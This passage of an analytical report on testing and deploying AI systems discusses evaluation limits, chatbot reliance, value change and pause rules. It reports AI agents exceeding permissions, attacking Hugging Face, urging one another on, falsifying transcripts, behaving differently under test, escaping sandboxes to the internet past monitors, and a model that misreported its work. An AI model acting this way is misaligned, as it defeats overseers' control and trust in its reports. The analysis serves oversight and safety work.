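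The tasks differ as well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents could also use far more computation than any customer gets, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. An agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet has less reason to look for a way around its limits. But a question about medical spending is an ordinary request too, so an ordinary task doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits.

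The rate of misbehaviour also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But METR found that of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack gathered pace, over 90 per cent joined it. The agents were reading one another's messages and urging one another on, so their decisions were not independent. One agent stopped, reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm, then resumed when another posted "GO". Formulas that treat each run as a separate trial can fail badly when agents influence one another, and even ten thousand clean runs of isolated agents are weak evidence of how the same agents will behave once they are in contact.

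### What a clean record can hide

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, say the general weakness is in the argument that connects a test to a claim about use. Even if the test is sound and the claim reasonable, someone has to show that the system in service resembles the one that was tested. From a review of 240 testing practices, they conclude that agents undermine every assumption usually used to show this. For example, an agent that keeps a memory is a slightly different system each week even if nobody updates it. They recommend narrower claims with expiry dates, and accept that some of the evidence can come only from service.

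*Evaluation awareness*, in which a model acts differently when it recognises a test, makes it harder to establish that tests resemble real use. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1 ordinary task in 100 but never when it knows it is being tested, and it recognises 99 tests out of 100. It will then exceed its permissions in only 1 test in 10,000. Testers could run thousands of tests, see no violations and calculate a low upper bound, even though violations were a hundred times more common in real use than in tests.

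Agents can also behave worse when they recognise that they are being tested. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were being scored and thought about it constantly, and much of what they did was meant to satisfy a scoring program they had misunderstood. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about scoring "metagaming". Someone who reads only the results can't tell whether agents behaved better or worse because they knew they were being tested.

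Developers have responded mostly by making tests more like real use. OpenAI replays recorded conversations for this purpose, and argues in its report on the long-horizon model that tests should match real tasks in length and variety. It concedes that the match will never be perfect, and relies on limited, monitored deployment to find problems that the tests miss. This helps as long as the agent doesn't treat monitored use as another test, and OpenAI warns in the same report that a persistent model can learn what a system that approves its actions fails to catch.

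A second difficulty concerns *monitorability*, the extent to which a person or program can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is doing and why. This reasoning was the best evidence in the Hugging Face case, where agents wrote that an action was arguably unauthorised and then took it. The agents went to great lengths to falsify the records of their actions, but METR found no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning. METR guesses that OpenAI's practice of not training on the reasoning may have left the models unconcerned about who reads it.

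GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is reportedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If so, fewer alerts may mean that the model behaves better or that monitoring catches a smaller fraction of cases, and the count alone can't show which. If that fraction, used in the earlier formula, falls from 80 per cent to 40, the upper bound on undetected misbehaviour doubles. The same misbehaviour also produces half as many alerts, so the monthly report seems to show an improvement. Staff can detect the change by planting test cases, but only if they repeat the test for each new model.

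OpenAI has responded by monitoring more and relying less on any one safeguard. It now requires monitoring of Astra-class models' reasoning whenever they use tools, and its monitors also examine actions and whole sequences. It has added network barriers meant to hold even if a monitor fails. These are sensible measures against a known weakness, but wider monitoring does not make obscure reasoning any clearer.

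Agents can falsify the records of their actions. METR found that agents had deliberately inserted false results into at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7 per cent. All the examples it found were small and obvious experiments. Greenblatt's summary of the same inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the difference.

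For the inquiry, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. Their remit did not cover whether the safeguards had worked. The transcripts were too long for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, and says the inquiry would not have been feasible in the time available without such help.

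## Can gradual deployment catch slow effects and changing values?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage within days. Other effects of AI take months or years, and a trial can miss them even if monitoring records every action. A lonely person may come to rely on a chatbot, or a civil servant may forget how to choose files by hand. People's values can also change while they use a system, so that they judge it by a different standard at the end of a trial than at the start.

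### Why a bigger trial doesn't help

To rule out rarer failures, an organisation needs more conversations, which it can get quickly by adding users. Adding users doesn't help detect an effect that needs long exposure. Suppose emotional reliance usually takes a year of daily use to develop. A six-week trial with a million people contains about 115,000 years of use, but nobody in it has used the system for longer than six weeks.

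Other effects appear only when many organizations adopt the same system. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one sound applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one sound applicant in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five buy the same model and feed it the same data, they make the same mistakes, and one sound applicant in ten can't borrow from any of them. No lender's own figures change, because each still refuses one in ten. Neither a longer trial at one lender nor separate monitoring at all five would reveal the problem, because detecting it requires combining their records.

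### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on emotional reliance, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups of about 109, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

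The assigned conditions had no significant effects. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

The second result is more striking, but the random assignment doesn't support it. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. The first result is also limited, because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT. It can suggest that voice is no worse than text over four weeks, but it gives no evidence of how either compares with having no chatbot.

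Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 participants either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day. The study found no significant overall effect on social health after three weeks. That is reassuring about short-term use, but the study could not detect effects that take longer than three weeks to appear.

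Longer studies are less reassuring, though most only observe people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that questioned the same people every four months. Those who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This order makes it less likely that the link is entirely due to lonely people turning to chatbots. A third cause, such as a slowly failing marriage, could still produce both, although the researchers found that major life events didn't lead to more chatbot use.

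An Aalto University team studied the effects of AI companions over two years. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the companions comforted users in the short term but could draw them away from human relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to less human interaction and, through that, to lower well-being.

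By contrast, *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that severely lonely students in China who talked regularly to Replika, a companion chatbot, were less lonely after one, three and five months. The conflicting findings may all be correct. A programme that offers a chatbot to isolated students may help them, while people who start using one on their own, with nobody checking on them, may drift further from their friends. But because the findings conflict, an organisation can't assume in advance whether the slow effect will be good or bad and plan for only that outcome.

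### One and a half million conversations

Anthropic has a far larger sample, but it consists of conversations rather than people followed over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define by three signs: a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking him, or write every message a user sends her boyfriend.

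A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe".

| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
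| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Below 1% |

The second and third figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never come back to tell Claude. The ratings are also rough. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels. By this measure, the model and the human agree even if one chose "mild" and the other "moderate".

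Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was too gradual for their release to explain it fully. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

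The disempowering share may instead have risen because the raters changed. Suppose 1,000 ratings include 50 for disempowering conversations and 500 for plain mistakes. If a better model reduces the ratings for mistakes to 200, the disempowering share rises from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent with no increase in disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility but don't claim to know the cause.

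Users gave more approval than average to conversations with disempowering potential and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had apparently made value judgments or taken actions that didn't fit their own values, and these conversations often contained signs of regret. A deployment gate that relies on user satisfaction will therefore tend to pass systems whose users haven't noticed the harm.

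The study's main limitation for detecting slow effects is that it examines each conversation separately. If everyone had five conversations a day and the severe cases fell at random, about three quarters of users would have at least one within a year. Alternatively, one user in 1,300 might have only severe conversations while everyone else had none. The actual distribution is probably closer to the second case, because *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an analysis of over 4 million conversations, found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional use. To find out who is getting worse, a developer would have to follow accounts over months, which would intrude on privacy more than anything in Sharma and colleagues' study.

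They don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who navigates by satellite and can no longer steer by the stars has lost nothing she needs to act on her values. By the same reasoning, a civil servant who can no longer pick files by hand may be no worse off. But the loss can still be serious for the department, which needs that skill to check the selector and to replace it if it fails.

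### When the standard changes

Designers who list a system's values at the start usually assume that the list will stay valid. Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish five ways in which it may not:

- A new value can *emerge*, as sustainability did in the twentieth century.
- An existing value can become *relevant* to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines once neighbours suffered from the noise.
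- Values can change in *priority*. Car designers used to concentrate on protecting the people inside, and gradually gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.
- A value can change its *meaning*. People once understood privacy largely as a room of one's own, and now think of it mostly as control over data.
- The *specification* of a value can change. When the European Union banned battery cages, animal welfare required different housing for hens, although the value itself may have stayed the same.

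Using a technology often changes people's values by giving them new information or experiences. When a few people began wearing Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera, others at the dinner table felt uncomfortable even when it wasn't recording. An indicator that counted leaked data would have stayed at zero despite their discomfort. A small trial can catch this kind of change because it can happen over a single dinner.

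The theory of *technomoral change* holds that technology and morality alter each other. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes this at three levels, using the example of the contraceptive pill. General values shifted as reproductive autonomy and privacy displaced chastity and fidelity in public debate. Principles, such as a right of access to contraception, also shifted, and people judged their own lives and their neighbours' differently.

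Earlier versions of the theory attributed moral disruption to the breakdown of routines, which turns habits into controversies. Nickel and colleagues object that routines can change without controversy, as when somebody moves to the city and gets used to it, and that controversy can start before anyone has used the technology. They think disruption comes from *moral uncertainty*, a period in which people don't know which values apply or how. It may affect some groups but not others.

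Changes that attract little public attention are hard to monitor. The home pregnancy test arrived in the late 1970s and let women learn of a pregnancy without a doctor. Historians have called this a "private revolution", but the press initially paid it little attention. An organisation that reviews its values only after public controversy would have missed it. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend a tool called ValueMonitor, which traces values in written sources even where the texts don't name them. It may detect changes before they make headlines, but not changes that nobody writes about.

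### Has the harm disappeared?

Suppose the tax department starts feeding bank records to the selector. In the first year, 60 per cent of taxpayers object that this invades their privacy. Five years later the selector still uses the same kinds of records, but only 20 per cent object, and the department reports that the privacy problem has largely been solved.

One answer is that the department is right. Privacy matters because people care about it, so if they no longer mind, there is little left to protect. This answer respects their judgment, but it also means a department could improve its score by ignoring objections until people gave up making them.

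The opposite answer is to judge the selector by the values people held before it arrived. Van der Weij and colleagues note that philosophers often take moral values to be independent of what anyone believes. On that view, a drop in complaints would not show that the selector is acceptable. But old values can be mistaken too. By the sexual morality of 1955, the pill did enormous damage, yet few people today think a regulator should have withdrawn it for that reason.

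A third answer is to examine *how* people changed their minds. Taxpayers may have learned that the records are safer than they feared, which is a good reason to object less. Or they may have given up because objecting achieved nothing. Philosophers call this second change an *adaptive preference*, and the usual example is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In that case, taxpayers object less even though the harm remains.

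I find the third answer the most convincing, and the department can partly test it. It can ask the same people the original question each year, along with their reasons. It can also offer a real choice, such as a form that keeps bank records out of the selector and takes no extra time or money. If most people opt out, they had stayed silent out of resignation. The test fails for young taxpayers who have never known anything else, because they didn't change their minds.

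Sharma and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they measure disempowerment against the user's authentic values and treat regret as one sign of it. But most users who acted on distorted beliefs kept believing them, and people can take years to realise they have lost themselves in a relationship. Regret is therefore a poor indicator when a system has changed someone thoroughly.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

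While an organisation waits for evidence about slow effects, people come to depend on the system in their work or their lives. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that the dependence may itself be the effect under study.

GPT-4o was the OpenAI model that had flattered users after an update in April 2025. When the company launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some missed a tool that suited their work, and others described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Free users couldn't choose it, so this figure understates how many people wanted it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands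 of people.

People complain when they lose a product that was good for them, so the protest doesn't prove that GPT-4o had harmed anyone. OpenAI was replacing an older product and hadn't declared it dangerous. But if the company had wanted to withdraw the model because it encouraged reliance, the people who relied on it most would probably have objected most. A developer therefore can't judge from the volume of protest whether it is taking away a benefit or ending a harm.

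Withdrawing a model can also do harm. Among Claude users with strong attachments, Sharma and colleagues found some who kept "memory files" to preserve an AI partner's identity between sessions and were distressed at the thought of losing it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Switching off a model overnight is a poor way to treat such users, even if they would have been better off never having used it.

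A developer could study how losing a model affects people by retiring it for randomly chosen groups over several months, with notice and help for people in distress. It could then compare those who had lost the model with those who still had it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying subscribers, who differ from free users in too many ways for a good comparison.

### Long-term cohorts and groups without the system

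The obvious remedy for short trials is to follow a group of people, called a *cohort*, for years. The cohort has to include people who stop using the system. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are harmed within two years, and 80 of them leave the study along with 420 others. Researchers who question only the remaining 500 will find harm in 4 per cent of them, when the true figure for all 1,000 is 10 per cent.

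AI models also change faster than researchers can complete long studies. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for about 15 months, so a two-year study that began on its first day would still have been running when it was replaced. Long studies can support conclusions about a kind of use, such as daily companionship, but seldom about the version available when the results are published.

A cohort needs a comparison group, and gradual deployment can supply one. If the tax department brings in the selector office by office, in random order, the offices still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have it. Suppose five of ten offices have the selector after two years. If the selector made no difference, all five would do worse than every office still waiting only one time in 252. With three offices in each group, the chance is one in 20. A strong, consistent effect would therefore show up even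 with few offices, but a modest one could easily be missed.

This comparison ends when the last office adopts the selector, which may be just when the slow effects begin. The department would be wise to keep two offices without the selector for several more years. Their staff would also stay skilled at choosing files by hand, so the department could fall back on them if it had to withdraw the selector. The drawbacks are any fraud those offices miss and the unfairness of treating taxpayers differently according to where they live. The selector would also still affect the two offices indirectly, because accountants who learn which files it tends to choose have clients everywhere.

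Keeping a group without the system is much harder for chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano could ask people to play word games for three weeks, but nobody can keep volunteers away from every chatbot for two years, and the volunteers' friends and teachers would still be using them. Researchers could instead pay a random half of existing users to stop for a month, but that would measure the effects of giving up a chatbot, which may differ a good deal from the effects of never having had one.

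### Fixed values, adaptable designs and expiry dates

Fixed reference values help most as a record. The department can keep asking its original privacy question, word for word, and publish the answers beside those to any newer question. If it wants to relax a standard, it should have to explain what people have learned since it was set. But the old values alone shouldn't decide whether the standard changes, as the example of the pill illustrates.

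Van der Weij and colleagues suggest designs that cope with changing values. An *adaptable* system lets people alter its parts or settings. A system with *flexibility in use* stays the same but allows several uses, like a thermostat that people can also turn by hand. A *value-robust* design remains good enough even if people later rank or interpret its values differently. To find one, designers score each option under several sets of values and choose the option with the best average score.

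However, an average can hide a very bad score. A selector that scores 10, 10 and 1 under three sets of values averages 7 and beats one that scores 7, 7 and 6. If the 1 stands for a serious violation of privacy, the second selector is clearly the better choice. For values that a design must respect, comparing the worst scores makes more sense. Adjustable settings have a different weakness. They serve the people who control them, and a taxpayer can't change the selector's settings.

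Adaptable design doesn't address dependence either. OpenAI had no technical difficulty replacing GPT-4o, but people objected to losing it.

An *expiry date* addresses dependence more directly. The department could authorise the selector for two years, after which it must stop unless somebody renews the permission based on new evidence. Supporters would then have to show that the system should continue, whereas without a date critics have to prove harm to end its use. Users who know the date from the start can also avoid relying too much on the system, which GPT-4o's users had no chance to do in August 2025.

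If loss of skill takes three years to appear, a renewal decision after two years will be made without evidence of it. The first permission should therefore cover few offices, and the decision to expand should wait until the first users have had the selector for at least three years. Renewal can also become a formality, because by the end of the second year the budget may depend on the selector's revenue, and a minister who has no other way to choose files will renew the permission whatever the evidence shows. The department could guard against this by switching the selector off for one week every three months and having staff choose the files themselves. If an office can't get through the week, the permission can't in practice be allowed to expire there.

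## When should evidence lead to redesign, and when to prohibition?

Suppose that two years after launch, the tax department discovers that its selector sends letters to honest seasonal workers three times as often as to other honest taxpayers. The department doesn't have to choose between keeping the selector and scrapping it. It has at least seven options:

| Response | What the department does | When it makes sense |
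|---|---|---|
| Continue | Leaves the selector alone and keeps monitoring | The finding is probably chance, or the harm is slight and easy to put right |
| Narrow the envelope | Stops running the selector on declarations with seasonal earnings | The harm affects only a part of the use that staff can separate from the rest |
| Roll back | Returns to last year's version | An update caused the harm, and the earlier version was acceptable |
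| Redesign | Changes the system, its purpose or its limits, and tests it again from an earlier step | Staff know the cause and have a promising repair |
| Suspend | Stops using the selector until it meets a stated condition | The harm may be serious and nobody knows the cause |
| Withdraw | Stops using this selector for good | Repairs have failed, or would cost more than the selector is worth |
| Prohibit | Rules out this kind of system or use altogether | Even a version that worked perfectly would be unacceptable |

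An organisation needn't take these measures in order. It can suspend a system within an hour, then spend months deciding whether to redesign or withdraw it. It can also combine measures. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released GPT-6 Astra but strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, so the system continued within narrower limits.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) adopt a definition of the AI life cycle in which an organisation may decide to retire a system at any point in its operation. They also want developers to keep the option of not building a system if people still object after trying to reach agreement.

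### Choosing a response

How fast the department acts should depend mostly on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. The department can apologise for a clumsy letter. But if it wrongly freezes a taxpayer's refund and she loses her flat because she can't pay the rent, releasing the money later won't get the flat back. When harm is hard to undo, it makes sense to stop the system first and investigate afterwards.

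The response should also depend on whether the people harmed can leave the system or influence it, which Dobbe and colleagues call "exit" and "voice". Someone who dislikes a chatbot's new manner can often switch to another chatbot, but a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. Seasonal workers are also few and scattered, so they may have little influence over the tax office. The department should therefore respond more strongly than it would if similar harm fell on people who had chosen the product and could drop it.

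The choice between a rollback and other repairs depends on the cause. If the extra letters began with a software update in March, returning to the February version should end them. If they began because a new tax form splits seasonal earnings between two boxes, the February version would probably make the same mistake. If the software is no worse than before but civil servants have begun to treat every gap in earnings as suspicious, the department has to change how they work. A wrong diagnosis can also appear correct. If the department rolls back the software just as the filing season ends, the number of letters will fall anyway, and everyone may credit the rollback.

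A promising repair may also fail in use, as Amsterdam found when its corrected welfare model showed a different bias in the pilot. Each failure is evidence that the fault can't be repaired. Suppose, for illustration, that half of such faults are repairable, and that each attempt on a repairable one has a 60 per cent chance of success. After two failures, the chance that the fault is repairable falls to about 14 per cent, and a third attempt has only about an 8 per cent chance of working. A department that has failed twice should at least need a new reason to try again.

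Finally, the purpose itself may be objectionable. One way to find out is to imagine the system working perfectly. A perfect tax selector would pick only fraudulent declarations, and most people would accept that. A program that makes fake nude pictures of real people without their consent becomes more harmful as it improves, so no redesign that keeps the purpose can make it acceptable. In other cases people disagree about the purpose, as when Amsterdam's welfare recipients objected to the city scoring applicants at all.

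### Targets and limits

Umbrello and van de Poel distinguish values to promote, which are targets, from values to respect, which are limits. This distinction helps separate a disappointing system from an unacceptable one. If the department hoped to find 15 per cent more fraud and finds 8 per cent more, it can reasonably improve the selector, accept the smaller gain, or decide that the gain isn't worth the expense.

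If the selector breaches a limit such as freedom from bias, the department has to bring it back within the limit or stop using it, regardless of revenue. Umbrello and van de Poel warn of "ethical white-washing", in which organisations cite worthy social goals to justify technologies that fail to respect basic principles. The department can guard against this by checking whether the selector stays within its limits before anyone presents the benefits.

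But the department rarely knows for certain whether it has crossed a limit. Suppose the limit is that honest taxpayers in any group may face at most twice the average chance of getting a letter. The department measures 2.1 times the average for seasonal workers, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7. It needs a way to decide what to do before it has better data.

### A rule for pausing

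The simplest method compares the expected harm of continuing with the loss from pausing. Let *q* be the probability that the system has a serious defect, *H* the harm the defect would do before the next review, and *C* the loss from pausing until then. The department should pause when *qH* is greater than *C*.

To use the rule, the department has to estimate *q*. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems like the selector have a serious defect. The department's monitoring raises an alarm for 80 per cent of the defective ones, and also for 10 per cent of the sound ones. Among 1,000 such systems, the numbers would be as follows:

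| | Defective | Sound | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 40 out of 135, or about 30% |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 10 out of 865, or about 1.2% |

Suppose *H* is 100 and *C* is 2, in the same unit. After an alarm, the expected harm of continuing is about 30, so the department should pause. Without an alarm, it is about 1.2, so the department should continue. About seven in ten alarms are false, but pausing after each one is still worthwhile because a pause does much less harm than an undetected defect.

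Before any monitoring, *q* is 5 per cent and the expected harm is 5, which is already more than the cost of pausing. If these figures are right, a department with no monitoring should not run the selector. A department with monitoring may continue only if a fairly reliable alarm has stayed silent. If the alarm caught less than about 65 per cent of defects, its silence wouldn't be enough to justify continuing.

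The department doesn't need an exact value for *H*. After an alarm, pausing is worthwhile if *H* is above about 7 (2 divided by 0.3). Without an alarm, *H* would have to be above 170. Officials who can't agree whether a defect would do 50 or 500 units of harm can still agree to pause after an alarm.

*H* should include only harm that pausing would prevent. If civil servants choosing files by hand would also treat seasonal workers unfairly, pausing prevents only the harm the system causes beyond theirs. Amsterdam had measured such a bias among its own caseworkers. A department that ignores the harm from manual selection will overestimate the benefit of pausing.

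### Harms that the rule can't weigh

*H* can include only harms that somebody has thought of, and the alarm detects only defects that somebody has decided to monitor. OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had no alarm for flattery, so the lack of an alarm was not evidence that the update didn't flatter users. The department could add an allowance for unknown harms, but it would have no basis for choosing an amount between one so small that the rule ignores those harms and one so large that it forbids every new system.

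The department can respond to unknown harms without estimating them. It can maintain the old process so that pauses cause little disruption, and let staff pause the system when something seems wrong, even if they can't say what. It can also give permissions an expiry date. A lower *C* makes it reasonable to stop on weaker evidence, which helps against both listed and unlisted harms.

Rights raise a different problem. Suppose the selector becomes so profitable that pausing it would cost 40 instead of 2. The expected harm after an alarm is still 30, so under the rule the department should keep using it. The rule permits more unfairness as the selector makes more money, and a limit should exclude that trade.

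For respected values, the department could instead set a standard of evidence that doesn't depend on revenue. It might pause whenever the probability that it is breaching the limit exceeds 10 per cent. With the figures above, it would pause after an alarm and continue without one.

Somebody still has to choose 10 per cent rather than 1 or 20, and a stricter standard leads to more unnecessary pauses. People who think rights are absolute may object that even a 1 per cent risk of violating one is too high. But every alternative also carries some risk, including having a civil servant work from paper files. If the standard is fixed in advance, nobody can relax it to save money when an alarm comes.

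Sometimes pausing threatens a right too. If a system pays benefits, suspending it may leave people without money for food, while running it may expose their medical records. Dobbe and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, call this a *hard choice*. The values are similar in importance but so different in kind that neither option is better, nor are the options equal. Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics can't resolve such a choice and that the people affected must be able to deliberate and dissent.

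They are right that a formula would only hide the choice inside a number. But nobody can convene a citizens' meeting when an alarm sounds at night, so if people are to have a say in the response, they must have it earlier, when the organisation sets its triggers.

### Stopping a clinical trial

Medical researchers have used such triggers for decades. Before a large trial begins, its protocol usually specifies when somebody will look at the interim results and how strong the evidence must be to stop early. An independent committee often sees the results for each group, but the researchers treating the patients don't. The committee may recommend stopping if the treatment is doing harm, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to give a useful answer.

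Under one common rule, a clinical trial stops early for benefit only if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times. Committees may stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence, because losing a treatment that would probably have failed does less damage than continuing to give patients a dangerous one. The tax department could likewise require strong evidence before giving the selector more autonomy, and act on weaker evidence when taking autonomy away.

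In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two drugs would have looked successful if researchers had measured only heart rhythm. Doctors had been giving drugs like these to people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting a steadier rhythm to save lives. Both drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in 1989 the researchers stopped giving them because more patients were dying on the drugs than on a placebo. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

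When deciding whether to stop a trial, monitoring committees consider unexpected side effects, faults in the data and results from other trials, as well as the stopping rule. Similarly, a sudden rise in letters from the tax office might mean that the selector is biased, or only that a clerk loaded the same file twice.

Fixed triggers guard against wishful thinking, but staff can handle unforeseen problems better by using their judgement at the time. The department can combine the two by requiring a pause whenever a trigger is met, then having staff decide what to do next. Staff may also call a pause on their own judgement, but they may not end one that a trigger requires until they have met its conditions for resuming.

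This arrangement works best when pausing the system causes little disruption. If a hospital depends on a system to prioritise emergency patients, the trigger could require a nurse to check every decision instead of switching the system off.

### Anthropic's pledge

A trigger holds only while the organisation remains committed to it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling risks from increasingly capable models, once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

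The case for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops and less careful ones carry on, the public may use the less careful developers' systems instead. A company is also more honest if it removes a promise it doesn't expect to keep. But under the new condition, Anthropic commits to pausing only when it is comfortably ahead and a pause would hurt it least. The pledge doesn't apply when competitors are close, which is when Anthropic has the strongest temptation to neglect safety.

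A voluntary trigger can still be useful, because outsiders can see when a company abandons it. Anyone could compare Anthropic's old and new policies and ask why they changed. If a company has never written down when it would stop, outsiders can't tell whether it has lowered its standards.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the growing concern behind the first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

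OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until smaller runs had provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

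OpenAI had set the trigger threshold in advance, but the pause also involved judgement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*). Nobody outside the company can check what its leaders feel. The conditions for restarting the largest run were also loose, because "more evidence" can mean almost any amount.

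The August changes had significant drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security requirements delayed frontier research, and that the expanded monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power on the work it covers. Unlike a pause, which is temporary, the monitoring will need that extra computing power for as long as it continues.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this run, staff stopped it roughly two hours late. They may have spent that time investigating,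 but such a rule is meant to ensure that they stop the agent first.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and explained why later that month. Teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the research environments and had reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

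That is much better evidence than a promise to be careful, since OpenAI attacked its own defences and fixed the weaknesses it found. But "trivially" doesn't rule out difficult routes, which a persistent agent may find. The evidence also came mainly from OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

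### A model that didn't meet the bar

On 28 September, during the second pause, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra was separate from the model involved in the incident eight days earlier. In internal tests, Astra sometimes went beyond its authorised work without asking, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes it as more deceptive than its predecessor.

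Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. That persistence can help with a hard programming problem, but it can do harm when the obstacle is a missing permission.

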